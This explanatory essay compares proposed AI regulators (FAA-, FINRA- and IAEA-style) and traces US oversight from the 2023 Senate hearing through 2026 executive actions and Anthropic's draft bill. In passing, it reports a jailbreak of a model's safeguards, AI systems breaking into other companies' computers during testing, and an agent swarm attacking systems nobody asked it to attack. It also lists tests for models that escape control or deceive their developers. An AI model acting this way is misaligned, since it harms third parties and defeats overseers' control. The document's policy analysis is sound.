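# A regulator for AI: proposals modelled on the IAEA, the FAA and FINRA, and the problem of regulatory capture

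## What a regulator does, and who checks AI models now

Most proposals for an AI regulator describe a body outside the AI companies with authority over the most capable models. It would set safety rules for these models, test them, and in some versions keep them off the market. The United States has no such body. Since 2023, company heads, senators and scholars have proposed several, most of them modelled on an institution that oversees another risky business. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants an agency like the FAA, which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body like FINRA, which polices stockbrokers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued for an international body like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. The standing objection to all these proposals is the risk of regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry's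 interests instead of the public's.

"Regulator" is a loose word, though. It covers at least six separate powers, and a body can hold one of them without the rest.

### Six powers, seen from an airliner

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States must meet existing rules, some of them very specific. For example, a full cabin must be able to empty within 90 seconds using only half of the exits. Writing such rules is called standard-setting. It is separate from checking whether an airliner meets the rules, but inspectors need the rules to do that check.

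Certification is a government finding that a product meets the rules. An aircraft manufacturer shows through calculations, ground tests and test flights that its design complies, and the government then issues a certificate for the design. Each aircraft built also needs its own certificate.

Licensing concerns the company. An airline must hold the government's permission before it sells a seat, and the government can withdraw that permission even when every aircraft in the fleet is sound, for instance because the airline trains its crews badly. (American aviation law confusingly calls this permission a certificate too. It works as a licence, because it attaches to the airline.)

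In an audit, an outsider compares what the airline claims with what it does. The auditor picks an engine from the maintenance log and checks whether the mechanics did the inspection recorded there. Auditors may work for the government or for a private firm. They write a report, and somebody else has to act on it.

Investigation starts after something has gone wrong. In the United States a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, works out why an aircraft crashed. Because it is independent, it can find fault with the aviation regulator as well as the airline. It can recommend new rules but cannot impose them or ground aircraft.

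The last power is to block or recall. The regulator can refuse to certify the design, which keeps it out of service, or ground a fleet that is already flying. This power costs companies the most, and the AI proposals differ over it more than over anything else.

All six carry over to AI models, at least in theory. A standard might cap the help that a model gives to someone building a biological weapon, and a certificate would record that the model had passed. In a recall, the company would switch off access, but this works only while the model runs on the company's own computers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

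### The institutions that the proposals copy

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the US Department of Transportation, holds most of the powers in the airliner example. It writes the standards, certifies designs, licenses airlines and pilots, inspects them, and can ground a fleet. The main exception is crash investigation, which it leaves to another agency.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does a similar job for civilian nuclear power in the United States. A utility needs a licence from the NRC to build and run a reactor. The NRC also posts inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down.

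The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees American stockbroking firms. The firms pay for it through fees, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) stresses that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

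The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) belongs to its member states. Under its safeguards system, governments declare what nuclear material they hold, and the agency's inspectors measure and count it to check that none has gone into weapons. If a government cheats, the agency can report it to the United Nations Security Council.

The NRC licenses reactors in the United States, and its orders bind the companies that run them. The IAEA, which people often confuse with the NRC, inspects states with their consent and has no power to license or close a reactor. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore not by itself give anyone the power to stop a company from releasing a model. A national authority would still have to do that.

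### Which models, and who tests them

Nearly every proposal covers only frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set of models covered keeps changing. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) listed voluntary promises that AI companies had made to the Biden administration. The promises applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which newer models have since far surpassed.

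Companies need to be able to tell in advance whether a law will apply to them. Lawmakers usually set a compute threshold, which applies the rules to models trained with more than a given number of floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates that number by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used that figure as its general threshold for reporting to the government.

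A compute threshold is practical because a developer can work out how much compute it will use before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and better training methods keep producing more capable models with the same amount of compute. LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, called compute thresholds an excellent first filter and advised California's policymakers to combine them with other tools, particularly tests of what a model can do.

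The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that runs such tests. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. It has some of the testers a regulator would need, but it does not certify models as the FAA certifies airliners.

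### Federal oversight since June 2026

The nearest thing to a national policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House had been about to sign a nearly identical draft in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to some models. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test results to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", so the definition depends on hacking ability and not on compute. Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a covered model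 for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", an early group that the government helps to choose. News reports have often described this window as a review before public release, which is slightly less precise than the order's text.

The order's section on frontier models also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This withholds a new power but does not remove powers that other laws already give to government departments, and a general provision near the end of the order leaves those intact.

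Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them. Export-control law lets the department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and showing such technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. On 12 June the department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own employees. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer that day, saying it had no other way to be sure of complying.

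Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought it trivial, because it turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said that government testers had helped to probe the safeguards before launch. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government published no technical case to set against its account, so outsiders cannot judge whether the recall was justified. That is a fair complaint about the procedure even if the officials were right about the risk.

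Within two weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the government made the request because the model's capabilities were close to those of Mythos, not because it had become more willing to intervene. OpenAI agreed, though Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported, citing the company's announcement, that customers needed government clearance for early access.

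CAISI then ran further tests, OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and on 7 July the company announced a general release for 9 July. *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report, cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. That may well be correct as a statement of law, but it is hard to reconcile with a launch in which the government vetted the customers, two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market.

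By then Mythos was available again to a limited set of users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary tests were final but gave no details of the measures or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during testing. On 4 August more than ten companies went to the White House to read the framework. Officials told them that it would not cover open-weight models for now and that the public would not see it, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).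 More than a month later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Next, on 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord in which the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a committee of each company's board read the results. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) pointed out that the companies already took some of these steps or had promised them before.

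A task force called the Super Intelligence Force follows up on the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC. On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the six companies. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Each is also to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies also write the standards and choose the auditors themselves.

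Federal practice in December 2026 is therefore lopsided. Testing and auditing rest on consent, and no company needs a licence or a certificate to release a model. Yet the government has shown that it can take a model away from its users in an afternoon. (Several states have passed laws of their own, which go further on disclosure and audits.)

### Regulation by negotiation

Critics of this arrangement don't all want the same thing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the June restrictions because, in his view, they put the American lead in AI at risk. Most other critics object less to government control itself than to the form it takes.

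*Presidential Regulation*, by the legal scholars Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), gave this form of regulation its name. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term to the summer of 2026, when informal talks led to the lifting of both sets of restrictions within weeks. They cite the scholars' complaint that presidential regulation is less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or the ordinary work of an agency. When the FAA wants a new safety rule, it normally publishes a draft, takes comments, gives reasons, and may have to defend the result in court. Export-control law exempts most decisions from those steps, so a company facing restrictions has little to appeal against and good reason to negotiate.

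Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy" and judged that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had in effect created a licensing regime, even though the June order disclaims one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that although the framework is voluntary, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for public rules instead of shifting instructions. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that allied governments that had come to rely on Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems lost it overnight.

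Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage over others. The large developers have read the testing framework, while most open-source developers have not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) treats this as a benefit to the firms already on top. This favouritism requires no new agency, which complicates the argument that doing without a regulator keeps the market open to competition.

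There is a case for letting officials improvise in an emergency. Congress has passed no law on testing frontier models, a new agency would take years to staff, and if officials really believed that a widely used model had a dangerous flaw, it would have been odd to wait for a rulemaking. But an emergency doesn't justify keeping the standard secret or making the company guess at the evidence. Anthropic complied, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that is set out in statute and based on technical facts.

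The three company heads each propose a more settled arrangement, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared their plans. In the table below, the funding column describes the existing institution, and the other columns describe its proposed AI counterpart.

| Model | Who runs it | Who pays | Can it block a release? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA (Amodei) | A federal agency | The federal government, largely from taxes on air travel | Yes, from the first day | Developers of models above a compute threshold |
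| FINRA (Hassabis) | A private standards body under federal oversight | The firms it oversees | Not at first; its reviews could later become a condition of market access | Developers that volunteer, and later perhaps all that want to sell in the US |
| IAEA (Altman) | An international forum led by the United States | Member states | Not directly; it could withhold certification, and with it access to frontier models and markets | Countries and companies that want that access |

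## The Senate hearing of May 2023: a licence for AI, and doubts about the agency that would grant it

The proposal to license AI companies and the main objection to it both came up at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee invited three witnesses: Altman; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by a software clone of his voice.

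The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), covers almost three hours of questions. It is odd to read now, because the industry's best-known executive repeatedly agreed when senators from both parties proposed a regulator.

### What Altman asked for

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, got the clearest answers of the morning by asking each witness to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day.

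Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", make sure that licence holders met safety standards, and take the licence away if they didn't. His second proposal was for the standards to be a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from the company's computers. His third was to require independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would say whether a model met the standards.

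Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer these rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and offered to send the names of people who would be. The exchange was friendly, but a senator was asking the head of a leading AI company who should regulate it. It is hard to say whom else he should have asked, since many of the people who knew how to test these models worked for the companies that built them.

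Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law would cover. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to come down as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face lighter rules.

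Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for a tool with so many uses. Altman answered that the licence was meant for what would come as companies approached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work), not for what models could do in 2023. On that account, the plan would have put little or no burden on anything OpenAI was then selling, so the company gave up little by asking for it. That doesn't make the request insincere, since the dangers Altman described also lay in the future.

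A month later, Altman (2023) gave written answers to the senators' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record*. He still supported licensing, along with registration and disclosure, and compared it with the licences common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He did not settle how to define the models covered or how to spare smaller firms.

Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman instead described how OpenAI decided whether to release a model. It sometimes set numerical targets, such as how often a model refuses a certain kind of request. At other times it made a broader judgement and released a model once its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. His candid answer exposed a gap in the plan, because an agency that refuses licences needs pass marks it can defend, and OpenAI,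 which was proposing the agency, did not have a full set of them.

### Drug approval, or rules for uses

Marcus wanted a review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Before releasing a product to 100 million people, a developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms. Qualified outsiders would judge that argument. The agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus also asked for public money for research on making AI trustworthy.

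A safety case places the burden of proof differently from Altman's plan. If a model only has to pass listed tests, a danger that nobody wrote a test for may be missed. A safety case at least lets reviewers ask about it. Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and source code. Outside programmers built it within weeks of OpenAI's release of plugins for ChatGPT. But a safety case also gives reviewers more discretion, so companies have more to gain by influencing them.

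Marcus thought the job needed a Cabinet-level organisation, because the existing agencies could each deal with only part of it. He also wanted an international agency, and perhaps a neutral research centre for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He admitted that he did not know how to persuade other governments to join. Altman agreed that the rules would need to apply worldwide and cited the IAEA as a precedent, an idea he developed later.

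Montgomery disagreed with both men. IBM favoured what it called precision regulation, which would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, in high-risk uses, test the system for bias and other harms. The European Union was then working on an AI Act along similar lines. Montgomery saw no need for a new agency and did not want to delay action on present harms when regulators already had authority in their own fields.

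Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators were short of money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono raised the harder problem that the same model can write a joke for one user and election disinformation for the next. IBM's approach works well enough for a bank's lending software, because everyone knows what the software is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't know in advance how it will be used. Under questioning, Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might need a licence and that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

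### The senators who wanted an agency

The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch, Dick Durbin and Cory Booker as supporting a federal AI agency at the hearing. They differed in their reasons and in how confident they were.

Graham, a South Carolina Republican, modelled his proposal on the NRC's licensing of reactors. He wanted an AI agency that was "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create", and that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Altman agreed that the agency should have that power.

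Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology, and so "we absolutely have to have an agency". He had introduced a bill for a digital commission while in the House. He pointed out that Congress had created independent commissions for the railroads and for Wall Street when those industries had developed faster than the law.

Durbin, an Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He hoped for a great American agency but worried that it would have no authority over AI from abroad.

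Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, compared AI with the car, which several federal agencies now regulate. He was also the most troubled by corporate power, and asked Altman whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman saw both benefits and dangers, and said one benefit was that there would be fewer companies to monitor. That is a real advantage, but an agency that oversees only a handful of companies also deals with the same few people year after year and has few other sources of information.

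### Outmatched, or won over

Blumenthal had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He added, "For every success story in Government regulation, you can think of five failures." His examples included the FDA, the SEC and the IAEA. He did not reject the idea of an AI agency, however, and said near the end of the hearing that Congress's slowness might be a reason to have one.

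Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's ranking Republican, had a different complaint. He said agencies don't work because "they usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He said this had been the pattern for the past hundred years, but allowed that an AI agency might be different.

Blumenthal worried that the agency would be unable to catch a company even if it tried, since it might lack the staff to repeat the company's tests or not know which questions to ask. Hawley worried that it would choose not to, perhaps because its officials had come to see things the industry's way or hoped to work there. People often confuse these worries, and the two failures can look identical from outside, since in both cases the regulator approves a model that it should have stopped.

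The remedies differ, though, and can conflict. An outmatched agency needs money, access to the models and people who understand them. Many of those people work in the industry, so the quickest way to gain expertise is to hire from the companies and let staff return to them. Strict rules against such moves protect the agency's independence but leave it fewer people to hire. More money helps with both problems, but it won't fix an agency whose leaders don't want to act.

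Marcus had raised capture before Hawley did, when Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman answered that American companies might fall behind China, and that rules OpenAI could afford to follow might crush smaller firms. Marcus added regulatory capture, by which he meant a show of regulation that changes nothing except that "we just keep out the little players". He still wanted an agency, but one designed to prevent capture.

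### Hawley's alternative: the courts

"Why don't we just let people sue you?" Hawley asked. He suggested that Congress create a federal right of action, so that anyone harmed by generative AI, for instance through false medical advice, could sue the company, alone or in a class action. Congress would also state that AI companies have no protection under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

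Altman seemed puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" He assumed that existing law already allowed it, but agreed that clearer laws would be good. He was more guarded in his written answers, where he wrote that developers, businesses that build on their models, and users should all bear responsibility, and that overly strict liability could lead companies to restrict useful and lawful speech.

Marcus thought lawsuits would make many lawyers rich but move too slowly, since a case can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether that was really slower than Congress. He argued that the threat of a suit works long before any verdict, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Marcus did not want to rule lawsuits out, but he doubted that they could deal with problems such as a foreign government producing billions of false stories, none of which does much damage on its own.

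Hawley's idea avoids much of the capture problem, because a company can cultivate one agency over many years but not every judge and jury in the country. Lawsuits also bring documents into the open. However, somebody usually has to be hurt first, and has to prove that the model caused the harm. That may be tolerable for bad medical advice, but lawsuits are poorly suited to the disasters that Altman wanted licences to prevent. A company that helped to cause an epidemic could never pay for the damage, and the threat of a suit deters a company only up to what it has to lose.

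### The doubters' own licensing plan

Less than four months after the hearing, the two sceptics themselves proposed a licensing body. They announced their framework on 8 September 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office calls for an independent oversight body. Developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with it. To hold a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before release, control their data and report serious incidents. The body could audit companies that applied, and its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules "to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns". (The revolving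 door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates.)

The plan also uses the courts, as Hawley wanted. Victims could sue, Section 230 would not cover AI, and state attorneys general might share the power to enforce the rules. These measures would probably protect against capture better than the ethics rules, because a state or an injured person could still act against a company if the agency was too lenient with it.

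The framework does less to address Blumenthal's own worry, which was about resources. It has nothing on the body's budget, what it could pay its scientists or how it would recruit them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* record (2025) shows that he raised the issue at a hearing on the framework four days after its release. He complained about the weakness of the Federal Election Commission and said that an oversight body would need "sufficient resources, and the will to act", but the framework provided mainly for the second.

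Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said at that hearing that licensing was indispensable for some high-risk uses. He compared it with the FAA's certification of a new Boeing. But he warned against a licence so hard to get that only a few big companies could hold one. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits and certifications necessary half measures and said that industry uses them to reduce laws to box-ticking.

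Blumenthal closed by saying that he could trace the framework's proposals to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses. This seems more like ordinary lawmaking than regulatory capture at the drafting stage, since the framework also exposed the companies to lawsuits, but it shows how much the Senate relied on the industry to explain what needed regulating. Kennedy thought that senators did not yet know enough to write a good bill and would probably take baby steps.

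No licensing law followed, and Altman also moved away from the idea. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts Altman's 2023 proposal with testimony at a hearing held after Biden left office. Mowshowitz thought this testimony opposed all meaningful regulation.

### Compulsory tests without a licence

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025 with a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. FedScoop contrasted it with President Trump's turn away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Government testers would look for signs that a model might escape human control, deceive its operators or help an enemy build weapons.

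The bill would require developers to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Releasing a model without complying would be illegal, and each day of violation would bring a fine of at least $1 million, with no maximum. A rich company could afford the minimum fine for quite a while.

The bill would require developers to take part in the programme and supply what the department asks for, but unlike a licence, it wouldn't make release depend on the results. A company that cooperated fully could put a model on the market even after an alarming report. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a plan for a permanent system, which could include licences or a new agency, and then update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

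The bill handles expertise better than the framework does. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has scientists and secure computers. Access to the weights would let its testers do more than read a company's own results. But the bill provides no money and no special power to hire.

The bill does less to prevent capture, because it drops both the conflict-of-interest rules and the right to sue. It does call for independent third-party assessments, but only "to the extent feasible", and they would be classified, like much of the testing. The programme would have no power to refuse a model, so companies would at first have little reason to capture it. But it would also draft the plan for the permanent regulator, and a company that shaped the draft would gain a great deal.

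The bill handles the compute threshold more carefully. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models it covers, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This would stop a secretary friendly to a company from quietly exempting it, but it would also slow any lowering of the threshold, which Altman had told Ossoff would be necessary.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action.

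## The case for a federal agency that certifies models as the FAA certifies aircraft

Brad Smith made the comparison with a new Boeing in passing in 2023, and Amodei based a proposal on it in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI had become like cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if their makers or users are careless. He wanted an agency like the FAA to oversee it. Anthropic published a more detailed framework at the same time, and a draft bill based on the framework leaked in October. The proposals differ, and none of them follows the FAA very closely.

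### How an airliner gets its certificates, and how it can lose them

The Boeing 787 is a useful example because it went through every stage, including a grounding.

A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which covers the design. The FAA and the company settle which rules apply. Most of these are already in the standards for large aircraft, but when a design has a feature the standards don't cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it. In 2007 the agency wrote them for the 787's large lithium-ion batteries. One required a design that ruled out runaway overheating.

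The company then shows, rule by rule, that the design complies. FAA engineers review the calculations and laboratory results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. A new type must also fly for at least 150 hours in conditions close to ordinary service, or 300 hours if its engines are new. Certifying an airliner usually takes five to nine years. Boeing applied in 2003 and received the certificate in 2011.

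The factory needs a production certificate, which the FAA grants once it is satisfied that the company's quality checks will catch any aircraft that does not match the approved design. Each finished aircraft receives an airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly.

FAA staff do only part of this checking. The agency also authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to review tests and approve documents on its behalf, a practice known as delegation. The FAA tries to keep the newest and most critical questions for itself. Delegation gives it far more expertise than it could afford to hire, but it became notorious after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

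Once an aircraft is in service, the manufacturer must report certain serious failures within 24 hours of confirming them. Airlines file their own reports. If the FAA finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft of the same design probably share, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify those aircraft. The public can normally comment before a directive takes effect, but in an emergency it takes effect at once, and it can ground the aircraft.

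In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston, and nine days later a battery in another 787 overheated on a flight in Japan. The FAA grounded the 787 the same day. Its order applied only to the six flown by an American airline, but regulators elsewhere quickly grounded the plane too. Boeing redesigned the battery and its casing, and the FAA approved the changes in April.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, yet two had failed before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. The board blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA, which had missed the flaw during certification. The government has to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days.

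### What Amodei and Anthropic proposed in June

Amodei said he had not wanted such rules in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He thought a law might create pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic instead supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. He thought disclosure was no longer enough, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws.

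Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. It could use this power only for the four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Companies would also have to guard their model weights, test their own defences and report safety incidents promptly.

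The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay turns this into more exact terms. Its rules would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train; and
- it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation) or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

To be covered, a developer must therefore meet the compute test and at least one of the two money tests. A laboratory with no sales that spends $2 billion a year on research and trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP is covered. A start-up that trains an identical model is not covered if it earns $200 million and spends $600 million on research. A software company with $5 billion in AI revenue is also not covered if all its models fall below the compute threshold.

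The compute figure is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order and in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so the rules spare small firms mainly through the money tests. Those tests would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

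Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable model, and a broader risk report every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's view of the risks.

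Companies would have 15 days to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that injures someone. An incident could also count as critical if a model deceived its developer to get around its controls and this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

The framework is much less definite about the power to stop a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, promises enforcement "with teeth", but the full text only lists possible approaches and allows lawmakers to begin with a lighter one. In the main option, an agency could act if a company had not completed its reports or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the company's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe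 despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggests several limits on the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for each of these remedies, require it to treat equally capable models alike, give companies a fast appeal, and forbid it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which came without a detailed explanation, shows why a company might want such limits. But the last one would weaken the agency. An FAA engineer who thinks a wing is unsafe can withhold approval, while this agency could not act on a danger unless the company or its evaluator had reported it.

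### Which parts of the FAA have a counterpart

The table compares the FAA's steps with the closest provisions in the June proposals.

| At the FAA | Closest provision for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards and special conditions | Four named risks | Pass marks |
| Type certificate for the design | Company tests and an evaluator's published review | Approval before release |
| Production certificate for the factory | A security programme for weights and training systems | A check on how the company trains the model |
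| Airworthiness certificate for each aircraft | None | Little, since copies of a model are identical |
| Delegation to the manufacturer's staff | Testing by authorised private organisations | Nothing; these testers are outside the company |
| Failure reports within 24 hours | Incident reports within 15 days | Speed |
| Airworthiness directive | None | An order to make a particular repair |
| Grounding | Restricted access in extreme cases | Any hold over copies outside the company |
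| Independent accident investigation | None | An investigator separate from the regulator |

The most important difference is that Anthropic's framework doesn't require approval before release. An airliner can't enter service until the FAA certifies it, so if the FAA is slow, the manufacturer has to wait. Under the framework, a company could release a model unless somebody stopped it, so the public would already be using the model if the agency were slow. The framework is therefore closer to a system of product recalls than to aircraft certification, despite the essay's comparison.

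Anthropic had some reason to stop short of proposing a certificate. Companies release new models every few months, so a five-year review would take far too long. A certificate would also need pass marks, which Altman couldn't fully supply in 2023 and which are still hard to set because of the limits on what tests can show. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist." A short compulsory review before release would still be possible, and it would bring the plan much closer to FAA certification.

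The lack of an accident investigator seems harder to defend. Incident reports would go to the agency and be exempt from public-records laws, so the agency might investigate a danger that it had itself overlooked, as the FAA did with the 787's battery. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation, but no federal law gives it the safety board's right to demand evidence.

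### The draft bill of October

The draft bill put some of the framework's options into legal language, generally choosing those that limit the government most. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". Cimino added that it did not include everything the company wanted to see in law.

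Under the bill described in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm the order might do to the company, its users and the public.

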